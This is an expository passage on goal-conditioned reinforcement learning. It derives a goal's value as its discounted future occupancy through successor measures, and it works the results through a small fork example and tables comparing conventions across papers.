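# Goals as reward functions: successor measures and goal-conditioned reinforcement learning

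## Background: rewards, values and goals in a decision process

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which agents learn by acting. The agent does something, its situation changes, and a number called the reward scores the new situation. In the ordinary setting, one reward function assigns these scores, and the agent learns to collect as much reward as it can. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning uses a family of reward functions, one for each situation a user might want the agent to bring about. The agent receives one of these situations as an input, called the goal, and has to reach it.

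One can write the goal "be in state $g$" as a reward function that gives reward only in $g$. The value of a policy under that reward is the discounted share of future time that the policy spends in $g$. A method for predicting where a policy will spend its time can therefore also score how well the policy reaches goals, and vice versa. Making this precise requires a few definitions.

### The decision process

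The standard model is the Markov decision process. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for where the process starts, a rule for how it moves, a reward function and a discount factor. A state is the situation the agent is in, and an action is something it can do there. "Markov" refers to an assumption about the movement rule: the next state depends on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there. With $S_t$ and $A_t$ for the state and action at step $t$,

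$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \Pr(S_{t+1}=s' \mid S_t=s,\ A_t=a).$$

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing, possibly at random:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \Pr(A_t=a \mid S_t=s).$$

The reward can in general depend on the state, the action and the state that follows. For goal-reaching, as Di Ventura and colleagues note, the last two drop out, so a function $r(s)$ of the state alone is enough. The agent's aim is to make the discounted sum of rewards large:

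$$G = r(S_0) + \gamma\, r(S_1) + \gamma^2 r(S_2) + \dots, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ gives rewards less weight the further they are in the future. At $\gamma=0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its value, and the weights on all steps add up to $1/(1-\gamma)=10$. Discounting can also represent the chance that the process stops, rather than impatience. Janner (2021), in *The successor representation, gamma-models, and infinite-horizon prediction*, describes a modified process that stops with probability $1-\gamma$ at every step, so a reward ten steps away counts for less because the process may well have ended by then.

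A very small example will serve for all the arithmetic from here on. Call it the fork, and set $\gamma=0.9$.

```
          L          ┌── g1
     ┌───────── J ───┤
s0 ──┤               └── g2
     └───────── K ────── g3
          R
```

The agent starts in $s_0$. Action L leads to a junction $J$, and action R leads to a corridor $K$. From $J$ the agent can move to $g_1$ or $g_2$, and from $K$ it can only move to $g_3$. All transitions are deterministic, and once the agent enters $g_1$, $g_2$ or $g_3$, it stays there forever.

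### Values and the Bellman equation

The value function of a policy gives the discounted sum of rewards to expect from each state when the agent follows that policy:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r(S_t)\ \Big|\ S_0=s\Big].$$

The Q-function gives the same expectation with the first action fixed in advance, after which the policy takes over:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r(S_t)\ \Big|\ S_0=s,\ A_0=a\Big].$$

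Because the process forgets its past, the future from the next state on looks like a fresh start. That turns the infinite sum into a relation between neighbouring states, the Bellman equation:

$$V^\pi(s) = r(s) + \gamma \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s').$$

Suppose the fork gives a reward of 1 for every step spent in $g_1$ and nothing elsewhere, and the policy goes left and then to $g_1$. An agent already in $g_1$ collects $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10$, so the value at $J$ is $0.9\times 10=9$ and the value at $s_0$ is $0.9\times 9=8.1$. If the agent instead tosses a fair coin at both choices, then $V(J)=0.9\times 5=4.5$ and $V(s_0)=0.9\times 2.25=2.025$. The Q-values of the two first moves are $Q(s_0,L)=4.05$ and $Q(s_0,R)=0$, so an agent can tell that left is better even from the Q-values of a coin-tossing policy. An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every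 state. An agent that knows the optimal Q-values exactly can act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

With temporal-difference (TD) learning, an agent can also use the Bellman equation to learn values from experience, without knowing the movement rule. After each observed step, the agent moves its value estimate for the state it left slightly towards the reward in that state plus $\gamma$ times its estimate for the state it entered.

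### Policies that take a goal as input

The policy that heads for $g_1$ has learned only that task. If we move the reward to $g_3$, the policy still turns left, and its value under the new reward is zero. It cannot respond to the change because the reward shaped it during training but is not an input when it acts.

A goal-conditioned policy has the goal as a second input:

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \Pr(A_t=a \mid S_t=s,\ \text{goal}=g).$$

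In the fork, a good policy goes left from $s_0$ when the goal is $g_1$ or $g_2$ and right when it is $g_3$. At $J$, it takes the branch that leads to the goal. If the agent is at $J$ with goal $g_3$, it has already made the mistake of going left. Both actions then have value zero and the reward favors neither, so something other than the training objective determines what the agent does.

Work on value functions with a goal input usually cites Schaul and colleagues (2015), who studied what are now called universal value functions, which take the task as an input along with the state and action. Di Ventura and colleagues treat goal-conditioned learning as the special case in which the task description is a state. *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* (Blier, Tallec and Ollivier, 2021) describes the obvious way to train such a function, which is to run any standard algorithm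 with a reward of 1 whenever the visited state equals the goal. This works in the fork. In a continuous space, where a state might be a list of joint angles, a random trajectory never hits a preselected point exactly, so the agent never receives the reward.

Researchers share one function among all goals in the hope that learning to reach one goal will help with reaching others, including goals not seen in training. Blier and colleagues accept this only "to some extent".

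### Counting future visits

The remaining object leaves rewards out altogether. The successor measure of a policy is the expected discounted number of visits to a state $x$, starting from $s$:

$$M^\pi(s,x) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}\{S_t=x\}\ \Big|\ S_0=s\Big].$$

For the left-then-$g_1$ policy in the fork, the row of $M$ that starts from $s_0$ has 1 for $s_0$, 0.9 for $J$, 8.1 for $g_1$ and 0 for every other state. The entries in a row sum to 10 for any policy, because the agent is in exactly one state at every step. Multiplying this row by $1-\gamma$ gives 0.1, 0.09 and 0.81, a probability distribution over future states called the discounted occupancy, $p=(1-\gamma)M$.

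Mathematicians had this object well before reinforcement learning did. Kemeny and Snell (1976), in *Finite Markov Chains*, a textbook first published in 1960, built the theory of random processes with finitely many states around what they called the fundamental matrix, from which the other quantities of interest follow by simple matrix operations. (They had programs for the IBM 704 that did the computing.) The easiest case is a chain with absorbing states, which the process can enter but not leave. Foti (2013), in *The Fundamental Matrix of a Finite Markov Chain*, gives the short version: if $T$ holds the probabilities of moving among the other, non-absorbing states, the fundamental matrix is

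$$N = I + T + T^2 + \dots = (I-T)^{-1},$$

and its entry for $i$ and $j$ is the expected number of times the chain is in $j$ if it starts in $i$.

The step from $N$ to $M$ is the stopping reading of the discount factor. Fix a policy, so that the decision process becomes a plain chain with some transition matrix $P^\pi$, and let the chain stop with chance $1-\gamma$ at every step. The probabilities of moving among the live states are now $\gamma P^\pi$, and putting that in place of $T$ gives

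$$M^\pi = I + \gamma P^\pi + \gamma^2 (P^\pi)^2 + \dots = (I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1}.$$

The total of 10 in each row is then the expected number of steps before the chain stops, counting the present one. Without discounting, a chain that is never absorbed has no such inverse, and the fundamental matrix needs a correction term. Keeping $\gamma$ below 1 avoids both problems.

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, brought the idea into reinforcement learning under the name "successor representation". Gershman, Moore and colleagues (2012), in *The Successor Representation and Temporal Context*, call it "essentially identical" to the fundamental matrix. Dayan asked how an agent should generalise what it learns about one state to others. Two squares on either side of a wall are close on the map, but the states that follow them may be very different. Dayan proposed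 that states should count as similar when similar states follow them. He showed that the TD methods already used to learn values could also learn such a representation, and illustrated this on a navigation task.

$M$ describes where a policy leads, and the reward function specifies what is worth having. This separation is useful because, as Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predictive representations*, an agent can recompute its values at once with the same $M$ when the reward changes. But a change in the environment's layout, such as one blocked passage, can alter entries throughout $M$, and so can a change of policy. In a maze example from the paper, the expected discounted visits to one state on the way to the goal are 0.16 when the agent wanders at random and 0.66 when it takes the shortest path. This dependence on the policy is easy to forget because the notation often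 drops the superscript.

Dayan's matrix needs a finite list of states. Later work got round this partly by tracking features of states in place of the states themselves (successor features), and partly by changing what kind of object $M$ is. Blier and colleagues took the second route. In a continuous space the chance of landing on any exact point is typically zero, so they define $M(s,X)$ for a region $X$, as a measure with total mass $1/(1-\gamma)$, and show that the matrix facts survive. In particular, $M$ is the only operator that satisfies its own Bellman equation,

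$$M = I + \gamma P^\pi M,$$

where the $I$ records the visit the agent is making right now. (A list of equivalent definitions earlier in the same paper prints the plus as a minus, which is a slip.) They also read $M$ as a sum over paths, in which each path from $s$ to $x$ contributes its probability times $\gamma$ to the power of its length. In the fork, the direct path to $g_1$ has length 2 and contributes 0.81, the path that then stays one more step contributes 0.729, and so on up to 8.1.

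Blier and colleagues distinguish $M$ from the goal-dependent value function. Both take a start and a target, but $M$ keeps the policy fixed as the target varies, while the goal-dependent value function uses the best policy for reaching each target. In the fork, with a reward of 1 at the target, the goal-dependent values from $s_0$ are 8.1 for each of $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$, which add up to 24.3. These values could not all be entries in $M$ for a single policy, because the entries in a row of $M$ sum to 10. Each value describes the future under a different policy, and the agent will experience only one of these futures.

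### Two conventions that change the numbers

Papers differ in whether they normalise $M$ and when they start counting visits. Here $M$ is unnormalised, $p=(1-\gamma)M$ is the normalised version, and counting starts at the present step. Dayan seems to have started there too, since *dayan1993*, a set of reading notes on his paper, gives the original matrix as a series that begins with the identity matrix. Gershman and colleagues, Carvalho and colleagues, and Janner start at the next step.

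Writing $M'$ for the version that starts with the next step, the conversion is

$$M'(s,x) = \frac{M(s,x) - \mathbf{1}\{x=s\}}{\gamma}.$$

If we count from the next step instead of the present, we divide the occupancy of every state by $\gamma$, but for the current state we first subtract 1 for the visit in progress. The same holds for $p$, except that we subtract $1-\gamma$ instead of 1. The table gives the entries from $s_0$ in the fork, again for the policy that goes left and then to $g_1$. It includes two recent papers that normalise and count from the present. *SUAF* (2026) is about improving policies for rewards that arrive only after training, and *BeJEPA* (2026) is about goal-conditioned control of humanoid robots.

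| Convention | Entry for $s_0$ | Entry for $g_1$ | Row total | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the present step, unnormalised ($M$) | 1 | 8.1 | 10 | Blier and colleagues; Di Ventura and colleagues |
| From the present step, normalised ($p$) | 0.1 | 0.81 | 1 | *SUAF*; *BeJEPA* |
| From the next step, unnormalised | 0 | 9 | 10 | Gershman and colleagues; Carvalho and colleagues |
| From the next step, normalised | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | Janner |

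The symbol alone doesn't show which convention a paper uses. *SUAF* uses $M$ for what is $p$ here, and it gives two formulas for $Q$ as if they were interchangeable, one with the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ and one without. At $\gamma=0.9$ they differ tenfold. Authors also sometimes change conventions between papers. Touati and Ollivier (2021) and Touati and others (2023) give slightly different training losses for the same method, which Di Ventura and colleagues attribute to the second paper dropping the present step.

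Whether occupancy is counted from the present step or the next rarely changes what an agent should do. From a given state, the visit in progress is the same whatever the agent does next, so it cannot alter the ranking of actions or policies. The choice does matter when the agent is already at its goal. If the agent leaves at once and never returns, its occupancy of the goal is $1-\gamma$ counted from the present step and zero counted from the next. When $\gamma=0$, the next-step version becomes an ordinary one-step model of the environment, as Janner observes, so it suits predictive modelling. The present-step version then puts all its weight on the current state and predicts nothing, but it fits a reward that the agent collects in the state it occupies, which is the convention used for $V$ and $Q$ above.

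## Deriving the value of a goal as its future occupancy

In the fork, the policy that goes left and then to $g_1$ had a value of 8.1 under a reward of 1 in $g_1$. Its expected discounted number of visits to $g_1$ was also 8.1, because the value and the count are the same sum. The proof is short, but the result is easy to misread because the probability it yields is not the chance of reaching the goal.

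### The identity

Fix a policy $\pi$ and a goal $g$ in a process with finitely many states. The goal reward is

$$r_g(x) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbf{1}\{x=g\}.$$

Putting it into the definition of the Q-function gives

$$Q_g^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t (1-\gamma)\,\mathbf{1}\{S_t=g\}\ \Big|\ S_0=s,\ A_0=a\Big].$$

No term in this sum is negative, so the sum and the expectation can change places:

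$$Q_g^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\mathbf{1}\{S_t=g\}\ \big|\ S_0=s,\ A_0=a\big].$$

The expectation of an indicator is the probability of the event it marks. Hence

$$Q_g^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\, \Pr_\pi(S_t=g \mid S_0=s,\ A_0=a) = p^\pi(g \mid s,a).$$

The right-hand side is the discounted occupancy of $g$ with the first action fixed. Averaging over the policy's first action gives the state value, $V_g^\pi(s)=p^\pi(g\mid s)$. The factor $1-\gamma$ only sets the scale. With a reward of 1 instead of $1-\gamma$, the value is the entry $M^\pi(s,g)$.

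The argument holds whether the policy is good or bad, and whether or not it takes the goal as an input. Since $g$ stays constant throughout the calculation, $\pi(a\mid s,g)$ can replace $\pi(a\mid s)$ everywhere.

Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, state the identity as their Proposition 1. They want it because any method for estimating probabilities then becomes a method for estimating a Q-function. Their reward looks one step ahead: it is $1-\gamma$ times the probability that the *next* state is $g$. Their occupancy, however, starts from the present step, and in the proof a factor of $\gamma$ goes missing when they shift the time index to join the two. Writing $Q'_g$ for the Q-function of the next-state reward, the correct relation is

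$$p^\pi(g\mid s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbf{1}\{s=g\} + \gamma\, Q'_g(s,a).$$

*Contrastive Difference Predictive Coding* (Zheng, Salakhutdinov and Eysenbach, 2023) avoids the mismatch by starting the occupancy at the next step too, with weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{t-1}$ from $t=1$. The mismatch is harmless in practice because, for a given state and goal, each quantity is an increasing linear function of the other, so both rank the actions in the same order.

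### The chance of being there at a random moment

The weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ add up to 1, so they are themselves a probability distribution, the geometric distribution. Let $\tau$ be a random time with $\Pr(\tau=t)=(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$, drawn without regard to what the agent does. Then

$$p^\pi(g\mid s,a) = \Pr_\pi(S_\tau=g \mid S_0=s,\ A_0=a).$$

The value of a goal is the chance of finding the agent there at time $\tau$. Eysenbach and colleagues use this to sample from the occupancy by drawing $\tau$ from the geometric distribution, then looking up where the agent was after $\tau$ steps. At $\gamma=0.9$, $\tau$ is 0 one time in ten and 9 on average, and slightly more than half of draws are 6 or less.

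In the fork, an agent that goes straight to $g_1$ is there from step 2 onwards. Its occupancy is 0.81 because $\tau$ is at least 2 with probability $0.9^2=0.81$. The agent is certain to reach $g_1$, and the remaining 0.19 is the probability that $\tau$ is less than 2, before the agent has arrived. At $\gamma=0.5$, the same policy would have an occupancy of only 0.25.

Authors often describe this value simply as the probability of reaching the goal. *PRTS* (2026), which uses the identity to learn contrastive representations, describes it more fully as "the probability of reaching goal" states *under the discounted occupancy measure*. The reference to the occupancy measure is easy to drop, but states that the agent is equally likely to reach can have different occupancies. Suppose the agent in the fork tosses a fair coin at both choices. It visits $J$ and $g_3$ with probability 0.5 each, but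 their occupancies from $s_0$ are 0.045 and 0.405, a ninefold difference, because the agent leaves $J$ after one step and never leaves $g_3$.

One can separate getting there from staying there. Let $T$ be the hitting time of $g$, the number of steps until the agent first reaches it, with $\gamma^T=0$ if it never does. Nothing before $T$ counts towards the occupancy of $g$, and from $T$ onwards the process looks like a fresh start at $g$. Therefore

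$$p^\pi(g\mid s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\gamma^T \mid S_0=s]\; p^\pi(g\mid g).$$

For $J$ the two factors are 0.45 and 0.1, and for $g_3$ they are 0.405 and 1. (A reward that counts only the first arrival keeps the first factor and drops the second.)

A high occupancy does guarantee a fair chance of arriving soon. If the agent is at $g$ at time $\tau$, then either it had reached $g$ by step $n$, or $\tau$ was later than $n$, which has probability $\gamma^{n+1}$. So for every $n$,

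$$\Pr_\pi(T\le n) \ \ge\ p^\pi(g\mid s) - \gamma^{n+1}.$$

*SUN* (2026), a paper on exploration, proves this bound for episodes that end at the goal, and the argument just given shows that it holds without that condition. The bound can be quite loose. For $g_3$ under the coin-tossing policy, it guarantees a chance of about 0.30 of arriving within 20 steps, while the true chance is already 0.5 after two. A low occupancy does not guarantee a low chance of arriving. The occupancy of $J$ is tiny, yet the agent gets there half the time, in a single step.

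Because $p$ is a distribution over states, one can also train a model to generate samples from it. In *Generative Temporal Difference Learning for Infinite-Horizon Prediction* (2020), Janner, Mordatch and Levine call such models γ-models. A γ-model jumps to the state at a geometrically distributed future time, rather than to the next state as an ordinary model does. The total time of two jumps in a row is not geometric, but mixing the results of one jump, two jumps and so on in the right proportions gives a geometric time with a larger discount factor. Going from $\gamma=0.9$ to $\gamma=0.99$ this way takes ten jumps on average, compared with a hundred single steps for an ordinary model, so prediction errors have fewer chances to compound.

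### One matrix for every reward

So far the goal has been a single state. Collecting the values of all goals, from all starting states, under one policy gives the whole matrix $M$. For the coin-tossing policy in the fork it is:

| From \ to | $s_0$ | $J$ | $K$ | $g_1$ | $g_2$ | $g_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 2.025 | 2.025 | 4.05 |
| $J$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
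| $K$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| $g_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| $g_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| $g_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Each row lists the discounted future occupancy of every state from one starting state. Multiplied by $1-\gamma$, the top row becomes 0.1, 0.045, 0.045, 0.2025, 0.2025 and 0.405, which add up to 1. Each column is the value function for one goal, with a reward of 1 at that goal and 0 elsewhere. The column for $g_1$ has 2.025 at $s_0$ and 4.5 at $J$, the same values we got earlier from the Bellman equation for this policy and reward. Columns have no fixed sum because any number of states can lead to the same goal.

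With $P$ for the policy's transition matrix, one can compute the table from either of the earlier formulas, $I+\gamma P+\gamma^2P^2+\dots$ or $(I-\gamma P)^{-1}$. (They agree because multiplying the sum by $I-\gamma P$ cancels every term except $I$.) Counting paths by hand gives the same numbers. There is one path from $s_0$ to $g_1$ of each length $n\ge 2$, with probability $1/4$, so the entry is

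$$\tfrac14\,(0.9^2+0.9^3+\dots)=\tfrac14\times 8.1=2.025.$$

The matrix satisfies two Bellman equations. The usual one, $M=I+\gamma PM$, relates neighbouring starting states and works on each column separately. Blier and colleagues also derive a backward one,

$$M = I + \gamma MP,$$

which works on each row and relates neighbouring destinations. It is a conservation law for visits: the agent can be in $x$ only because it started there or because it has just come from somewhere else. For $g_1$ seen from $s_0$, visits arrive from half the visits to $J$ and from all earlier visits to $g_1$, so the entry should be $0.9\times(0.225+2.025)=2.025$, as it is. A value function for one reward has no equation of this kind, because it does not record where the reward will come from.

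Now take any reward function $R$ on the states. Splitting the expected reward at each step by where the agent is,

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\sum_x \Pr_\pi(S_t=x\mid S_0=s)\,R(x) = \sum_x M^\pi(s,x)\,R(x).$$

With the rewards written as a column of numbers, this is $V=MR$. A general reward is a weighted mixture of single-state goals, and its value is the same mixture of their values. Suppose $g_1$ and $g_2$ give a reward of 1 per step and $g_3$ gives 1.5. Then

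$$V(s_0) = 2.025\times1 + 2.025\times1 + 4.05\times1.5 = 10.125,$$

or 1.0125 after multiplying by $1-\gamma$. Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues (2024), in *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation*, write the normalised form as an expectation: $(1-\gamma)V(s)$ is the average reward of a state drawn from the discounted occupancy. In other words, 1.0125 is the reward to expect when checking on the agent at the random time $\tau$.

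The same derivation works for Q-functions once the first action is fixed. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that a policy's successor measure, once learned, gives that policy's Q-function for any reward without further training.

$V=MR$ gives an average over runs, and a single run may be far from that average. In the fork, the average discounted share of time spent in $g_1$ is 0.2025, but one run in four spends 0.81 there and the rest spend none. With the rewards above, the average normalised return is 1.0125, but half of all runs end on the left and collect 0.81, while the other half collect 1.215. A user who cares about bad outcomes as well as average ones needs the spread across runs, which is lost in the averaging that produces $M$. Wiltzer and colleagues therefore treat a run's occupancy as random and learn its distribution. From this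 they can recover the whole distribution of returns for a new reward function, provided the reward in each state is deterministic.

### Continuous states

In a continuous space with smooth noise in the movement, the agent has no chance of hitting an exact goal state. Every policy then has value zero, and the identity reduces to $0=0$, which doesn't help the agent choose an action.

The same derivation works for a region $X$ around the goal. If the agent receives a reward of $1-\gamma$ anywhere in $X$, the value is $p^\pi(X\mid s)$, the discounted share of time it spends in the region. As the region shrinks towards a point, its occupancy shrinks to zero, so the reward must increase to keep the value above zero in the limit.

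This requires a way to measure the size of the region. Volume would do, but Blier and colleagues use the data: let $\rho(X)$ be the share of recorded states that fall in $X$, and set the reward in the region to $(1-\gamma)/\rho(X)$. The value is then the ratio

$$\frac{p^\pi(X\mid s)}{\rho(X)}.$$

If a region holds 1% of the recorded states and 3% of the policy's discounted future, the ratio is 3. In the limit, the reward becomes infinitely high at one point and zero elsewhere, which is a Dirac delta, and the ratio becomes a density. For the unnormalised measure one writes

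$$M^\pi(s,dx) = m^\pi(s,x)\,\rho(dx).$$

We choose $\rho$ because an algorithm only has to sample states from it, without knowing its formula, and sampling states from a dataset is easy.

The result is a density rather than a probability, so it can exceed 1. Only its average over the data is fixed, at 1 for the normalised version. The density also depends on the dataset, because doubling the share of recorded states near $g$ halves the density at $g$ for every state, action and policy. This does not change the best action for reaching $g$, but it can reverse a comparison between two goals. A goal with density 5 may be harder to reach than one with density 2 if the data contain few examples of the first. If the policy reaches a region that the data do not cover at all, the density does not exist there.

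The present step causes a separate problem. The agent is in its current state with certainty, so $M(s,\cdot)$ has a spike of mass 1 at $s$ that no smooth density can represent. Blier and colleagues offer two ways to handle it. One can ignore the spike and accept an approximation, or write it out separately and let $m$ describe the remainder:

$$V^\pi(s) = R(s) + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[m^\pi(s,x)\,R(x)\big].$$

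The second form can be exact when the movement noise is smooth. Counting from the next step removes the spike, which may be part of that convention's appeal in work on robots. In a continuous space, the next-state reward that Eysenbach and colleagues use is the probability *density* of landing on the goal at the next step. This density is finite whenever the noise is smooth, so nobody has to choose a distance or a tolerance. In a deterministic environment, it is again zero or infinite.

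Blier and colleagues point out that when every state is a possible goal, each visit to a state is a success for the goal located there. Their learning rules use this fact to learn from an infinitely rare and infinitely large reward, by replacing the random reward with a finite term.

### Goals that leave most of the state open

Users seldom care about the complete state. "The block is here" says nothing about where the arm should be, and a full state as the goal would require the arm to be in one particular pose as well. Let $\varphi(x)$ be the part of the state that matters, here the position of the block, and let $g$ be a value of $\varphi$. The reward becomes $(1-\gamma)\,\mathbf{1}\{\varphi(x)=g\}$, and the same derivation gives

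$$V_g^\pi(s) = \Pr_\pi\big(\varphi(S_\tau)=g \mid S_0=s\big) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{x:\,\varphi(x)=g} M^\pi(s,x).$$

When several states satisfy a goal's description, the goal's occupancy is the sum of theirs. In the fork, the goal "at the end of a left-hand branch" covers $g_1$ and $g_2$, so the coin-tossing policy has occupancy $0.2025+0.2025=0.405$ for it, the same as for $g_3$. The goal "within five centimetres of this point" works the same way, with $\varphi$ equal to 1 inside the circle and 0 outside. *FOCA* (2026), on adapting robot models that turn images and instructions into actions, uses the identity in this form, with the feature of the next state in the reward.

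When $\varphi$ is continuous, the sum again becomes a density, now over feature values. Blier and colleagues define it as the pushforward of $M$ by $\varphi$, which moves each future state's mass to its feature value. The pushforward is smaller than $M$ but suffices to evaluate any reward that depends only on $\varphi$. The starting state must still be complete, because the block's position alone is not enough to predict what happens next.

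The pushforward differs from successor features, which track only the expected future value of $\varphi$. Say a policy pushes the block to the left edge of the table half the time and to the right edge otherwise. The block's average position is then the middle of the table, where it never comes to rest. Successor features based on position alone give only this average, which is not enough to determine the value of a goal at either edge. The pushforward can give that value because it keeps the two edges separate.

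### One policy, or one policy per goal

The results above on rows, totals and $V=MR$ assume that the policy stays fixed while the goal varies. A goal-conditioned agent's policy changes with the goal. $V=MR$ still holds for each goal, but $M$ is then the matrix of that goal's policy.

This is why the optimal values of $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$ summed to more than a row of $M$ can. Each value, expressed as an occupancy, is the probability that the agent is at $g$ at the random time if it is pursuing $g$. The three occupancies are 0.81 each and sum to 2.43, so they do not form a probability distribution over goals.

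Averaging over goals gives a distribution again. If a user asks for each of the three goals equally often and the agent always complies, its occupancy of each from $s_0$ is 0.27. These add up to 0.81, as they would for any single policy that always ends in one of the goals after two steps. Pooled recordings from such an agent reflect this average. Eysenbach and colleagues note that the critic they fit to pooled experience estimates the value of a goal under the average policy, not under the policy for that goal. Similarly, *FOCA* targets the occupancy under its demonstrators' behaviour, so this occupancy measures how often people who may have had other aims ended up at $g$.

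Optimal goal values also don't combine the way the entries of $M$ do. With the earlier rewards of 1, 1 and 1.5, the weighted sum of the three best occupancies is $0.81+0.81+1.215=2.835$, but the most any policy can collect is 1.215, by turning right. The sum is too high because each best occupancy comes from a different policy, and the agent can follow only one. Optimal behaviour for a mixed reward needs the successor measure of a policy that is optimal for that mixture.

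Blier and colleagues interpret the total of the optimal values over all goals as a measure of how many different places the agent can choose to reach, discounted by the time it takes. At one extreme, actions have no effect, and the agent moves to a random state at every step. Every policy is then equally good for every goal, and the unnormalised total is $1/(1-\gamma)$, as for a single policy. At the other extreme, the agent can move directly to any state with a single action. It can be at any chosen target from step 1 onwards, so each target other than the starting state has an optimal value of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, and the total is infinite if there are infinitely many states.

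Two actions are enough for this to happen. In another of their examples the states are finite strings of 0s and 1s, and the actions append a 0 or a 1. The agent can never return to a shorter string, so it visits each state at most once. Once the first action is fixed, it can choose among $2^{k-1}$ strings that are $k$ symbols longer, each worth $\gamma^k$. Counting the present state as well, the total is

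$$1+\sum_{k\ge1}\gamma^k\,2^{k-1}.$$

At $\gamma=0.4$ this is 3, compared with 1.67 for any single policy. For $\gamma \geq 1/2$ it is infinite, because the number of goals grows at least as fast as their values shrink, even though no single goal has a value above 1. Blier and colleagues build a similar example on a square, so the effect also occurs with continuous states.

An infinite total also undermines the standard way to rule out spurious solutions to the Bellman equation. The equation for a single policy can have such solutions when there are infinitely many states. For example, if an agent wanders left and right along the integers at random, one can add a term that grows exponentially in one direction, and the equation still balances. Blier and colleagues say such solutions "believe there is an infinite reward at infinity". For a single policy with bounded rewards, one can exclude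 them by accepting only bounded solutions. This doesn't work for optimal goal values, because the correct solution may itself have infinite total mass. Blier and colleagues show that the equation for optimal goal values never has a unique solution, because assigning infinite mass to every set of goals always satisfies it too.

Setting all values to zero and then allowing the agent one more step at a time gives a sensible solution. The values can only rise as the horizon grows, and they converge to the smallest solution of the Bellman equation, in which all value comes from goals the agent reaches after finitely many steps. With finitely many states, this is the only solution with finite total mass, and the usual uniqueness argument applies to each goal separately.

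## Choosing what counts as reaching the goal

At $\gamma=0.9$, an agent that passes through $g$ at step 2 and never returns has an occupancy of $0.1\times 0.81=0.081$, while an agent that arrives at step 2 and stays has an occupancy of 0.81. Whether this tenfold difference is appropriate depends on the task. A robot arm that has to hold a part in place fails if it only passes through the goal position, but a courier only has to reach the door.

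The goal reward used so far rewards the agent for every step it spends in $g$. A first-arrival reward gives a discounted reward of 1 when the agent first reaches $g$, and nothing afterwards. A step penalty subtracts 1 for every step until the agent arrives. The table gives the scores of four behaviours. For both step penalties, the episode ends when the agent reaches $g$.

| Reward | At $g$ at step 2 only | Arrives at step 2, stays | Arrives at step 4, stays | Never arrives |
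|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupancy | 0.081 | 0.81 | 0.656 | 0 |
| First arrival | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.656 | 0 |
| Discounted step cost | −1.9 | −1.9 | −3.44 | −10 |
| Undiscounted step cost | −2 | −2 | −4 | −∞ |

Current benchmarks define the goal reward differently. *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned RL Algorithms and Research* (2024) uses an occupancy reward, while *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives 0 at the goal and −1 elsewhere, with discounting. The two are equivalent if the episode continues after arrival, because a reward of −1 for every step outside $g$ gives the same discounted return as a reward of 1 for every step inside it, minus a constant (10 for a discount factor of 0.9). They are not equivalent if the episode ends at the goal.

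### Arriving and staying

The difference between the top two rows comes from the split of occupancy into getting there and staying there, $p(g\mid s)=\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T]\,p(g\mid g)$, which Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, prove as a lemma on the way to a distance between states. The first factor measures how quickly and reliably the agent arrives, and the second how well it remains. Applying the same fresh-start argument to the time $T^+\ge 1$ of the next visit after leaving the starting step gives the second factor in full:

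$$p(g\mid g)=\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{T^+}\mid S_0=g]}.$$

An agent that stays put has $T^+=1$ and scores 1. One that leaves and immediately returns has $T^+=2$ and scores 0.53, and one that never returns scores 0.1.

For a single goal state, there is no trade-off between the factors, because a policy that gets to $g$ as well as possible from everywhere else also gets back as well as possible after leaving. *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2026) proves that a stationary policy (one that ignores the clock) is optimal for occupancy exactly when it is optimal for discounted first arrival with no deadline. This equivalence relies on the paper's convention that an agent starting at the goal earns nothing until its next visit. If the starting visit counts, as it does here, the first-arrival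 reward does not depend on what the agent does at $g$. Every policy that is optimal for occupancy is then still optimal for first arrival, but the converse can fail because a policy that is optimal for first arrival may leave $g$ when it could have stayed.

The trade-off returns when the goal leaves part of the state open. Suppose the goal is a position, and a trolley can either rush there by step 2 and roll past for good, or brake and stop there at step 4. Occupancy favours braking, by 0.656 to 0.081, and first arrival favours rushing, by 0.81 to 0.656. For a set $G$ of goal states the formula becomes

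$$p(G\mid s)=\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^T\,p(G\mid S_T)\big],$$

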